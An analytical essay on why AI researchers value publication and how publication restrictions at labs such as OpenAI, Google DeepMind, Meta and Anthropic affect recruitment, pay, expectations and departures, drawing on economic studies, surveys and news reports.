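Published papers help researchers show other employers how good they are, which is hard to tell from an interview. A paper names its authors, anyone can read it, and reviewers outside the authors' company have judged it. A researcher who spends three years making a secret model train twice as fast may have done better work than most published authors, but her non-disclosure agreement may stop her from describing it to another lab.

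Papers also establish who developed a method first, which is one reason researchers hurry to post preprints. A researcher at a secretive lab may see a student elsewhere become famous for a method that the lab has already used for a year.

Publishing also makes it easier to go back to a university. Universities choose professors largely by their papers, and a hiring committee that sees no papers after 2023 can't tell whether a candidate was doing brilliant secret work or had stopped doing research. In *Career Update* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained that he briefly considered applying for a faculty post when he left Google DeepMind. He had a long list of recent papers, though he said he had to force his way through the lab's rules to write them.

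A patent can give researchers some of the public credit that a paper does. US law requires a patent application to name everyone who contributed to the invention, and the patent office normally publishes it after 18 months. But the application has to describe the invention, so a lab can't use a patent to credit researchers for work it wants to keep secret indefinitely.

### Do papers get people hired?

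The best evidence comes from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that posts both accepted and rejected papers online with their reviews. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper there between 2017 and 2020. It compares accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar reviews, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance near the borderline depends a good deal on luck, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

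Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect is large, given that only 11% of new computer-science PhDs joined one of the six in 2020. It was largest for students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), who have had less time to build a reputation. Among students, men became more likely to join a top company and women more likely to get a permanent-track university job.

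The comparison probably understates how much secrecy harms researchers. The rejected authors still had a paper that anyone could read, and they could submit it to another conference, whereas a researcher whose lab forbids publication has no public paper at all.

Papers also help people who already have jobs in industry. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023) matched more than 40,000 LinkedIn profiles to people who earned computer-science PhDs at leading US departments between 1980 and 2021. Outside the biggest technology companies, researchers with a new paper were 27% more likely to change employers within a year than similar colleagues without one, and 51% more likely to move to a top company. Some may have published because they already planned to leave, so the paper may not have caused every move.

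Wu's evidence on patents is more informative. About a quarter of industry papers had a matching patent application, usually a sign of a more valuable idea, and only the employer knew about the application for 18 months. During that time, researchers with a paper and a matching application were less likely to leave than those with only a paper. Once the applications became public, these researchers were 13% more likely to leave and 35% more likely to move to a top company. Evidence that their work was valuable seems to have helped them only when other employers could see it.

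Apart from concerns about hazards and trade secrets, a company has a reason to restrict publishing because its best researchers are harder to poach if rivals don't know who they are. A publishing ban may therefore make researchers want to leave while also making it harder for them to find another job.

Wu found the strongest effects outside the top companies. A researcher at a famous lab may need papers less, because other employers already assume the lab hires good people. The news site Sifted reported that many AI engineers still regarded DeepMind as an excellent name on a CV.

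### What scientists would give up in order to publish

If researchers value publishing, they should accept lower pay in return for it. Comparing salaries makes this hard to test, because employers offer the best researchers both more money and more freedom. Suppose an outstanding biologist can earn $100,000 in a job that forbids publishing or $90,000 in one that allows it, while an average biologist can earn $80,000 or $72,000. If only the outstanding biologist chooses to publish, she earns $90,000 and the average one earns $80,000, so publishing seems to go with higher pay, even though either would have to give up 10% of their salary to publish.

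Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists had received. Employers that let biologists take part in open science offered lower pay, even when he left out university jobs. This result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

Part of the pay gap between universities and industry exists because different kinds of people choose each career, not because scientists give up pay for scientific freedom. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) put the gap at 28%, or 13% after adjusting for these differences.

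Stern's method measures what employers offer, and individual scientists may value publishing much more or less than that. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. Some were unwilling to give up publishing at almost any price. But more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

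*The Price of Silence* reports an earlier survey in which Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. If someone would take $90,000 at an open company but wanted $105,000 at a secretive one, publishing was worth $15,000 a year to that person. The jobs were imaginary, and people may answer differently when offered a real contract.

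Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about scientific values, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred academia. An AI lab can offer both a good salary and far more computing power than any university. A secretive lab could therefore avoid many of the problems with restricting publication by hiring people who don't mind the restrictions.

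Higher-ability scientists tend to value publishing more. In a 2011 version of their study, also called *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach reported that these scientists expected higher pay everywhere and wanted a larger increase to give up publishing. This is compatible with Stern's result, because an outstanding biologist may accept a pay cut to publish and still cost more than an average one. A lab that bans publishing has to pay her even more or not hire her.

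None of these surveys covered today's AI labs. Stern studied biologists, and Sauermann and Roach surveyed students before the boom in AI hiring. Machine-learning researchers may value papers more than biologists do, because companies in their field recruit at conferences. But these researchers can also earn far more by giving up publishing.

### Motives other than a career

Sauermann and Roach found that scientists put a higher price on being able to publish the more they wanted recognition from other scientists and wanted to contribute to society, and a lower price the more they cared about money. A lab can satisfy some of these motives without letting anyone publish.

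Curiosity is probably the easiest motive to satisfy without publishing. A researcher who wants to know how a large model works can find out inside a secretive lab, and may learn more there than at a university that can't afford to train one. But she also needs freedom to choose her questions. One former DeepMind scientist told Sifted that he left partly because he wasn't sure his projects would survive the lab's push towards products. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found his own company, made the point more bluntly in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Both men were worried about losing control over their research, which could happen even at a lab that published everything.

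Recognition is harder to give for secret work. Colleagues can admire a result in an internal memo, and at a large lab those colleagues may include many of the world's experts on the subject. But they can't tell anyone outside the lab about it, and a researcher who leaves loses most of that reputation.

Some researchers want to publish because they believe in open science, and this motive is the hardest to satisfy with money or praise. Carlini wrote that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because no single organisation could learn quickly enough to make the technology safe. He also thought papers should be written for scientists, without the exaggeration of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. Paying him more to keep quiet would have addressed neither concern. He was less troubled by commercial secrecy, and accepted that Anthropic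 didn't publish its work on training better models.

Some scientists have none of these motives. Sauermann and Roach found that some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Writing a paper takes weeks, and a researcher who prefers building things may be glad when an employer doesn't ask for one.

### Why companies let them publish

Companies have long known that researchers like to publish. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), an interview study, found that all the industry researchers interviewed still considered publishing important, though some at start-ups accepted that they might not be able to concentrate on it. The researchers understood that companies allowed publishing partly to attract other researchers. One company paid its staff extra for publishing. Other researchers criticised Apple for not publishing and often took this as a sign that its machine-learning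 research wasn't very advanced.

Nur Ahmed, a researcher at MIT, tested whether companies publish to recruit. For *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, he combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications by American AI companies. When companies tried to hire more AI researchers, they published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. *The Big Reveal* (2022), a seminar version of the study, adds that the effect was particularly strong when companies wanted people with PhDs or other advanced skills.

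A company might advertise more jobs and publish more papers simply because its research is going well. Ahmed tried to account for this by using differences in how exposed companies were to AI. His conclusion depends on his argument that this exposure affected their need for AI staff but did not directly affect their publishing. Because he studied job advertisements and not salaries, he also can't show how much pay would make up for losing the right to publish. And the data come from before ChatGPT, when companies had less reason to hide their work on language models.

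Ahmed also found that when companies were competing for staff, they chose less commercially valuable papers to publish. A lab may therefore be able to meet its researchers' career needs without releasing its most sensitive work. A researcher with five results can still build a public record if the lab withholds one of them. But a researcher who works only on the lab's most valuable model may have nothing else to publish.

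### A worked example

Suppose a young researcher has two offers for the next three years. An open lab would pay her $400,000 a year and let her publish, while a secretive lab would pay $500,000 a year and forbid it. Over the three years, the secretive lab would pay her $300,000 more. These figures are illustrative.

After three years at a lab, a researcher may need a public record, perhaps because the lab closes her team and nobody elsewhere knows her work. If a lack of recent papers then kept her for four years in a job that paid $150,000 a year less than she could otherwise have earned, she would lose $600,000.

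If she has a 30% chance of needing the papers, the expected cost of not having them is 0.3 × $600,000, or $180,000. She would still be $120,000 better off at the secretive lab. In general, she gains by taking the secretive job when the extra pay is more than the chance of needing a public record multiplied by the cost of not having one. The table shows how the answer changes with the extra pay.

| Extra pay per year | Extra pay over three years | The secretive job pays off if the chance of needing papers is |
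|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $90,000 | Below 15% |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | Below 50% |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | Below 100% |
| $1 million | $3 million | Any figure |

The answer also depends on what she wants to do later, so two colleagues with the same skills and offers could sensibly make opposite choices. Suppose she hopes to become a professor and would need $2 million to make up for losing that chance. The extra $100,000 a year is then worth taking only if the probability that she will want to go back to academia is below 15%.

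To compensate each researcher for a 30% chance of losing $600,000, the lab would have to pay them at least $60,000 a year extra. For 200 such researchers, that is at least $12 million a year. A small start-up might not be able to afford that, but it would be a minor expense for a leading AI company. The example ignores tax and interest, and leaves out anyone who wants to publish for benefits that money can't replace.

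### Is the incentive weaker in 2026?

Pay is the strongest reason to think so. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used US Census records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while those for the top 1% at universities rose from $301,000 to only $392,000. A few people have since received much higher offers, including as much as $100 million from Meta to researchers at rival companies, according to The Decoder. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (August 2026) listed shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, among the attractions drawing staff away from DeepMind.

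Researchers were already accepting higher pay and fewer publications before the largest offers. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, while their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after joining a top company, researchers were publishing about 57% less than those who had taken permanent-track university jobs. Some may have taken these jobs despite wanting to publish more than their employers allowed.

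For many researchers, papers may mainly be a way to get hired. They publish as students, a company hires them because of it, and they publish much less afterwards. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* describes a model in which the most cited researchers, about five years into their careers, were 100 times more likely to move the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A secretive lab can choose whom to hire based on papers they wrote at university, without publishing many of its own.

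Products can also replace papers as proof of skill. A researcher who helped build a chatbot that millions of people use doesn't need to persuade an employer that the work mattered. But it is harder to show which part of the product she built, and a secretive lab may not let her explain. Former colleagues can vouch for her, but their recommendations help most within the small group of labs where people have already worked together. They help less if she applies to a university or moves to a new field.

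High pay can also leave researchers freer to insist on publishing, because someone who has already earned several million dollars can afford to turn down the next million. Carlini acknowledged that being able to leave a good job over a disagreement about publishing was a privilege, and that Anthropic might not give everyone the assurances it gave him.

His case and the "career killer" remark show that publishing still mattered to some researchers in 2025, but not how many. The large studies can't settle this for 2026 either. Akcigit and colleagues' earnings figures end in 2021, and Miserocchi and colleagues' career records end in 2023. Neither Wu's study nor Miserocchi and colleagues' includes OpenAI or Anthropic among its top companies.

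The incentive to publish has probably weakened most for established researchers with valuable shares and many contacts. It is probably still stronger for junior researchers, whose work few people outside the lab know. A ban on publishing would hurt them most, but they are easier to replace than well-known scientists, so a lab has less reason to change its rules for them.

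## What were researchers led to expect when they joined?

Researchers who joined OpenAI in its first two years, or DeepMind before 2023, had good reason to expect to be able to publish. OpenAI had announced this in writing, and DeepMind was famous for its papers. When a lab tightens its rules, these researchers may lose the career benefits of a paper and also feel that the lab has gone back on its word. How strongly they feel this depends on what they heard before they joined.

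### OpenAI's promise and Sutskever's email

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with no need to earn money for investors. Its founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", in papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. They hoped that the company's goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field", so they were clearly addressing potential recruits as well as the public. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), the announcement coincided with that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). When it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, OpenAI still said that it published at top conferences and gave away software tools.

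Three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk, one of its two chairmen. He was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system rapidly becomes vastly more capable. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

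He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." The full text is on the site Internal Tech Emails.

OpenAI (2024) released the exchange after Musk sued the company, to show that he had known its openness would be limited. The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, but VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted the whole sentence.

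The email shows that some of OpenAI's founders knew by January 2016 that the openness might be temporary, but recruits could hardly have learned this from the announcement. The nearest thing to a warning was a wish to spread AI as widely "as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review quoted it at the time. (The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".) Later recruits had much clearer notice from the 2018 charter, in which OpenAI predicted that it would publish less. The email doesn't prove that the founders set out to mislead anyone, since Sutskever's reason for closing later was safety, and one email can't show what interviewers told candidates.

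### Apple, Facebook and Google

Apple was secretive at first but later became more open. By 2015 it had published no AI research. It told its AI staff to lock their offices when they went out and didn't tell them what similar teams were doing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Bloomberg that the strongest researchers didn't want "a closed environment where it's all secret", as 9to5Mac (2015) reported. A longer extract, which the blogger pbokelly (2015) posted in *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development*, includes the questions that Bengio thought decided where these researchers went: who their colleagues would be, how much freedom they would have, and whether they would remain part of the scientific community. Bengio wasn't entirely neutral, since OpenAI named him as an adviser six weeks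 later.

In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, told the NIPS conference that the company would now let its AI researchers publish. Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016) reported that one of his slides read, "Can we publish? Yes." SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that he said the aim was to attract and keep talented researchers. Apple's first AI paper came out before the end of the month, and Fortune (2016) wrote that the company's earlier ban on publishing had hurt its recruiting.

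Google and Facebook already let their AI researchers publish. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* reports that Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, had said a month earlier that Apple's closed approach could stop it from hiring the best people. He was competing with Apple for those people, so the remark also promoted his own lab. Google was using a new residency programme, built around AI research and publication, to attract more experts.

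Apple's experience is good evidence that managers believed openness helped them recruit, but weaker evidence that secrecy makes recruitment impossible, because Apple was hiring dozens of AI staff under the old rule. It also wasn't clear how much freedom to publish Apple was now offering. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) asked whether the change would cover many of Apple's findings or only those it considered safe to disclose. A student who saw the slide could have expected far more freedom than Apple meant to give.

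### The psychological contract

Researchers who study organisations call such expectations a psychological contract, meaning what an employee believes she and her employer owe each other, whether or not anyone wrote it down. QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach*, a summary of the research for child-welfare agencies, explains that these beliefs can come from explicit or implied promises. A breach occurs when the employee concludes that the employer hasn't kept its side. The anger and sense of betrayal that may follow are called violation.

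These psychological contracts can concern pay, or longer-term things such as support and a meaningful job. *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes* (Topa, Aranda-Carmena and De-Maria, 2022) adds that studies of volunteers and civil servants point to a third kind based on ideology. Publishing could be part of any of the three. One researcher may see papers as part of her pay because they help her get the next job, while a colleague may have joined because he thought the lab existed to do open science. If the lab restricted publishing, he might be insulted by a bonus that would satisfy her.

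In *The Impact of Economic Factors on the Relationships Between Psychological Contract Breach*, Jayaweera, Bal and colleagues combined results from 90 articles covering 95 groups of employees to see what people do after a breach. They measured each relationship as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Correlation with breach |
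|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to quit | 61 | 20,753 | .34 |
| Actually leaving | 6 | 6,869 | .18 |
| Performance of the main job | 34 | 8,287 | −.22 |

A correlation of .34 means that breach accounts for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in people's intention to quit. That is a moderate effect, so pay, family and the quality of the work could also matter a great deal. *How psychological contract violation impacts turnover intentions of knowledge workers* reports a slightly higher correlation, .41 among knowledge workers, between intention to quit and violation, the angry reaction to a breach.

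The figure for actually leaving is less reliable. Nearly nine-tenths of the people were in one of the six studies, which found a correlation of only .09. Weighting the six studies by size gives an average of about .10, which fits the paper's margin of error (.07 to .12) much better than .18 does. An earlier meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues in 2007 found no reliable link with leaving. So a broken expectation seems to make many employees want to leave, but far fewer leave because of it.

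Even this may overstate the effect, because most of the evidence is correlational. Someone who already dislikes her manager may be quicker to decide that the company has broken a promise. But the studies cover many kinds of jobs and promises, and AI researchers who lose the right to publish may react more strongly than average because other labs are eager to hire them.

### Early recruits and later ones

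Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, quotes a former DeepMind engineer who thought the change had divided staff by when they joined. The engineer said that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," but that Google then suddenly asked them to build products. This is one anonymous person's view of several hundred colleagues' motives, and it concerns products as much as papers. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan reports a Google spokesperson's reply that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

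There is better evidence that long-serving staff react worst when a company changes how it is run. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied about 100 young technology companies in Silicon Valley between 1991 and 1995. They asked founders how they had meant to run the company and current chief executives how they ran it now, then compared the answers on three points: what would keep people at the company, how managers would control the work, and what sort of people they would hire.

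Companies that had changed more lost more staff. In the simplest version of the analysis, the square root of a company's annual staff turnover, in percent, is 2.59 plus 0.66 for each point that changed. About 7% of staff would then leave each year if nothing had changed, and about 21% if all three points had. (The paper gives the difference as only 3.92 percentage points because it squares the gap between the two square roots.) The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, which Baron and colleagues call "old guard disenchantment".

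The companies most like a research lab followed what Baron and colleagues call the "star" model. They hired outstanding people, gave them interesting problems and left them alone, much as universities do. Abandoning this model, or one based on family-like loyalty, seemed especially disruptive. But only eight companies in the detailed comparison abandoned either model, and just one went from the star model to a bureaucracy. Baron and colleagues also couldn't tell when the changes happened, so in some companies employees may have left before the model changed. In a later study of young Silicon Valley companies, changing the employment model did more damage than replacing the founding chief executive, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007).

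If early recruits object most to publishing restrictions, objections should fade as a lab replaces them or hires many more people. A scientist who joined DeepMind in 2021 had no warning of either the 2023 rule that products come first or the later six-month embargo. Someone who joined in late 2023 could have read about the rule but not the embargo. A recruit in 2026 could have read about both before taking the job, so she would have little reason to see them as a broken promise.

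A lab's growth rate gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. If its staff grows by a fraction *g* each year, the original staff make up at most 1/(1 + g)^t of the total after *t* years, even if none of them leave. At the growth rates in Nolan's article, the 2022 staff would make up at most 38% of DeepMind's researchers and engineers after four years, 7% of OpenAI's and 2.5% of Anthropic's. If a tenth of DeepMind's remaining 2022 staff also left each year, their share would be about 25%.

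On this reasoning, OpenAI should now have little trouble from people who remember its founding promise, because few of them remain. But those few may include senior scientists whose departure would hurt the lab far more than losing the same number of other staff. A lab can also disappoint its newer staff by tightening the rules again. A mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2025, knowing that it kept its training methods secret, may still not have expected Mark Chen's reported instruction to stay away from mathematics that might break cryptography.

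New recruits can also arrive with outdated expectations. Baron and colleagues considered whether people hired just after a change might leave soonest, because the company's reputation hadn't caught up with how it now worked. They found more support for the idea that employees hired before the change leave because they are disenchanted, but both could happen at once. A graduate might have chosen DeepMind in 2024 because of AlphaFold and learned only after joining how many colleagues had to approve a paper. Employers can also renew the old expectations, as Anthropic did when it gave Nicholas Carlini assurances about publishing.

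When researchers who expected to publish leave and are replaced by recruits who knowingly accept a ban, the sense of betrayal goes away, but the recruits still have no papers from that job to show their next employer.

### Labs that announce their limits first

A lab can avoid breaking expectations by telling candidates about its restrictions before they join. Anthropic did this publicly in March 2023, when it explained that it generally didn't publish capabilities research. Given how fast it has grown, most of its researchers must have joined since then. They may disagree about whether a particular paper counts as safety research, but they knew that the lab would draw a line somewhere. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a less useful comparison, because its 2018 policy also covered people it had already hired.)

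When labs tell recruits about publishing restrictions in advance, they lose people before they join rather than after. Apple's AI staff knew about its secrecy when they joined, but Apple still had to change the rule because some researchers wouldn't apply. Anthropic's growth suggests that this loss can be small, although valuable shares and a successful product may have attracted people in spite of its rules. A fair test would compare how many researchers leave when labs with and without such warnings tighten their rules by the same amount.

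### Does an expectation bind a lab?

A general promise of openness probably gives researchers little they could enforce in court. Being "strongly encouraged to publish" doesn't entitle anyone to release a particular paper, and a non-disclosure agreement is much more specific. A researcher who wants a firm right to publish would do better to get it written into her contract.

Musk's lawsuit came closest to testing OpenAI's founding promises. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and he accused it of breaking commitments to remain a non-profit and to release its language models openly. OpenAI replied that there had been no formal founding agreement (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and one of its lawyers argued that Musk had given the money without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026). Neither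 decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk was also a donor and co-chairman who had received Sutskever's email, so a ruling on his claim might not have helped an employee who had seen only the public announcement.

The moral claim is stronger, but it has limits. Someone who turned down another job because of a lab's stated openness has a fair complaint if the lab restricts publishing to protect its profits, particularly if its leaders expected to do so when they hired her. Her complaint is much weaker if the lab withholds a paper that would help criminals break into hospital computer systems, because the patients never agreed to bear that risk for her career. Even then, the lab owes her an honest explanation, and perhaps help in showing other employers what she has done.

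Researchers' expectations limit a lab mainly because disappointed researchers can harm it, for example by resigning. They can do so whether or not the lab actually promised them anything. A researcher who misunderstood a recruiter may resign just as readily as one who has the promise in writing, and a lab can break a clear promise with little harm to itself if the people who heard it have left or now own valuable shares.

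QIC-WD advises employers to avoid unrealistic promises during recruitment. An AI lab that already had a full staff would lose almost nothing by following this advice. OpenAI would have lost more in 2016, when it was a new non-profit competing with Google and Facebook for the same small group of people, and openness was one of the main things it could offer them.

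## What do researchers do when publication is restricted?

When a lab restricts publication, some researchers complain, some push their papers through anyway, and some leave. But few object to every restriction, and most of the best-known departures also had other causes. This weakens the claim that researchers limit what a lab can withhold, because staff who accept its rules or would have left anyway put little pressure on it.

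### What researchers think of pre-publication review

The best evidence on attitudes is now seven years old. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed researchers in September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

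In one survey, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that universities, companies and governments that do machine-learning research should practise pre-publication review. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of a project, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Eighty-four percent said a high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and detailed methods, but should only be encouraged to share code and training data. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between industry and academic researchers.

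These answers suggest that researchers don't oppose restrictions as such. Most accepted that somebody should consider possible harm before a paper is published, and most didn't insist on releasing the trained model, which is often the easiest part of a project to misuse. Company researchers answered much as academics did, so the support didn't come only from people whose employers were unlikely to stop a paper.

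However, Zhang and colleagues asked about a mild form of review, which they described as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. A researcher can favour such a discussion and still be angry when a manager blocks her paper for commercial reasons.

The answers on sharing suggest that resistance is likely to start when a lab blocks a paper entirely, because that withholds the description of the general method, the one thing nearly all respondents thought researchers must always share. OpenAI published GPT-3's general method but kept the model, which few respondents would have considered a breach of their duty to share. DeepMind's six-month embargo falls in between, since it delays the description.

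These figures are approximate. Each person rated only three of the seven parts, so at most about 225 people rated any one of them, which gives the 84% a margin of error of about five points. The respondents were also more likely to work in academia than the people who didn't reply. The survey went only to researchers with papers at leading conferences, so it missed engineers who work on products and may not care about publishing.

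Newer figures are hard to find. A University College London team surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but it focused on their values, their hopes for AI and the public's role in it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports the views of roughly 2,400 people, mostly connected with the ICLR conference, on how openly conferences should review papers, not on whether an employer may hold a paper back.

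### Leaving in order to publish

Nicholas Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025 is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over publication restrictions. He had joined Google Brain in 2018 and wrote that getting papers approved had since become considerably harder. He blamed DeepMind's leadership but praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

Before he left, he suggested to colleagues how the leadership could improve the process. He said he had fought hard for this for several years. He also got his papers out by being willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He didn't explain what that involved. He may have argued with reviewers until they gave in, or he may have skipped a step, which would mean that DeepMind's rules were easy to evade.

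Carlini pointed out that an outsider might have thought he was publishing "just fine". So a lab's list of papers can look healthy because a few stubborn researchers fight to publish their work, while colleagues with less patience or a weaker position give up.

He had choices besides Anthropic. Several funders were interested in a security non-profit that he had partly planned. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of large models before their release. He also preferred technical work to advising, and he could easily leave if he didn't like it.

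Before he accepted, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers. He concluded that they agreed with him that companies should publish what they learn from security research, because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. Much as the survey would suggest, he objected only to particular limits, and Anthropic's secrecy about training and products didn't deter him.

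Carlini planned to stay at Anthropic for a year. In April 2026, the blog post *Fun toys* still described him as a researcher there, so the arrangement seems to have suited him.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because the limits on publishing had become too much for him, but this was only part of one of his three main reasons. He also wanted to be less biased about the company, and he felt that after more than six years he had done much of what he had set out to do there. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

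Looser rules would have solved only some of this. Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and he noted that they often dismissed companies' warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype. Readers might have discounted his papers even if nobody at OpenAI had reviewed them. Carlini had less of this problem because other researchers can test an attack on a model no matter who publishes it.

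Brundage also expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems by leaving, so he would be freer to publish but would know less about what the labs were doing. He doesn't seem to have left in anger. He still thought many people should work at OpenAI, and in a post that Obsolete quotes, he said the company had offered to support his new work.

### The dispute at Meta

In autumn 2025, Meta began requiring researchers at its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) to put their work through an additional review before publishing it. The Information, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported that some of the researchers saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Meta had been pushing FAIR to help with its products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Two people said Yann LeCun, who had co-founded the lab in 2013, had wondered aloud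 to colleagues in September whether he should quit as its chief scientist.

According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". As at DeepMind, both accounts could be accurate, because an extra review can delay or discourage papers without blocking any.

In November LeCun told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that Meta planned to work with the new company as a partner. It would be easy to blame the publication rules for his departure, but he had plenty of other reasons to go:

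- The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links his thoughts of resigning partly to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence labs.
- The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* mentions reports that he had struggled to get money for fundamental research.
- He now reported to Alexandr Wang, who was 28 and, in LeCun's view, had no experience of research.
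- He considered large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them.

In an interview about leaving Meta, which The Decoder summarised, LeCun complained about pressure to keep quiet. He was sure that many people at the company would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end. But that dispute was about his public opinions, and letting FAIR publish every paper wouldn't have ended it.

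Meta had also lost researchers while it was still very open. More than half of the researchers who wrote its paper on Llama, the company's best-known language model, left within months of publication, according to Fortune (2025). That paper came out in early 2023, more than two years before the additional review, so freedom to publish hadn't been enough to keep them. In October 2025 Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, so any count of departures that autumn would have to separate resignations from layoffs.

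### Do tighter rules explain DeepMind's losses?

A few famous cases can't show how often researchers leave over publication. Zeki Data, a British company that analyses where skilled people work, studied 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026.

Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

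The embargo became public in April 2025, but the two figures are more than three years apart, so they can't show whether the ratio dropped before the embargo, after it, or steadily throughout. Jeff Dean had told Google's AI researchers in February 2023 that products came first, so part of the tightening had already happened when the ratio stood at 12. That starting figure may also be unusual, because Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new hires, the ratio for that quarter was far too high.

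The ratio of hires to departures can fall even if no more people are leaving. A lab that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12. If it hires 20 the next year and again loses 10, the ratio falls to 2.

More generally, suppose a fraction *d* of a lab's staff leaves each year while its headcount grows by a fraction *g*. The lab has to hire *d* to replace the leavers and *g* to grow, so its ratio of hires to departures is (*g* + *d*)/*d*, or 1 + *g*/*d*. The table applies this formula to Zeki's estimates of growth rates since 2022.

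| Lab | Growth per year | Ratio if 10% of staff left each year | Zeki's ratio | Share leaving each year that would give Zeki's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 | 5.7 (2025) | 21% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 | 22 (2025) | 7% |

If each lab lost a tenth of its staff every year, the difference in growth alone would give Anthropic a ratio more than four times DeepMind's. The last column is very rough because it combines growth rates averaged over several years with recent ratios. If DeepMind's growth has slowed to 10% a year, for example, a ratio of 2 means that 10% of its staff are leaving each year, not 27%. The figures make it likely that DeepMind has become less attractive compared with Anthropic, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of its researchers are leaving.

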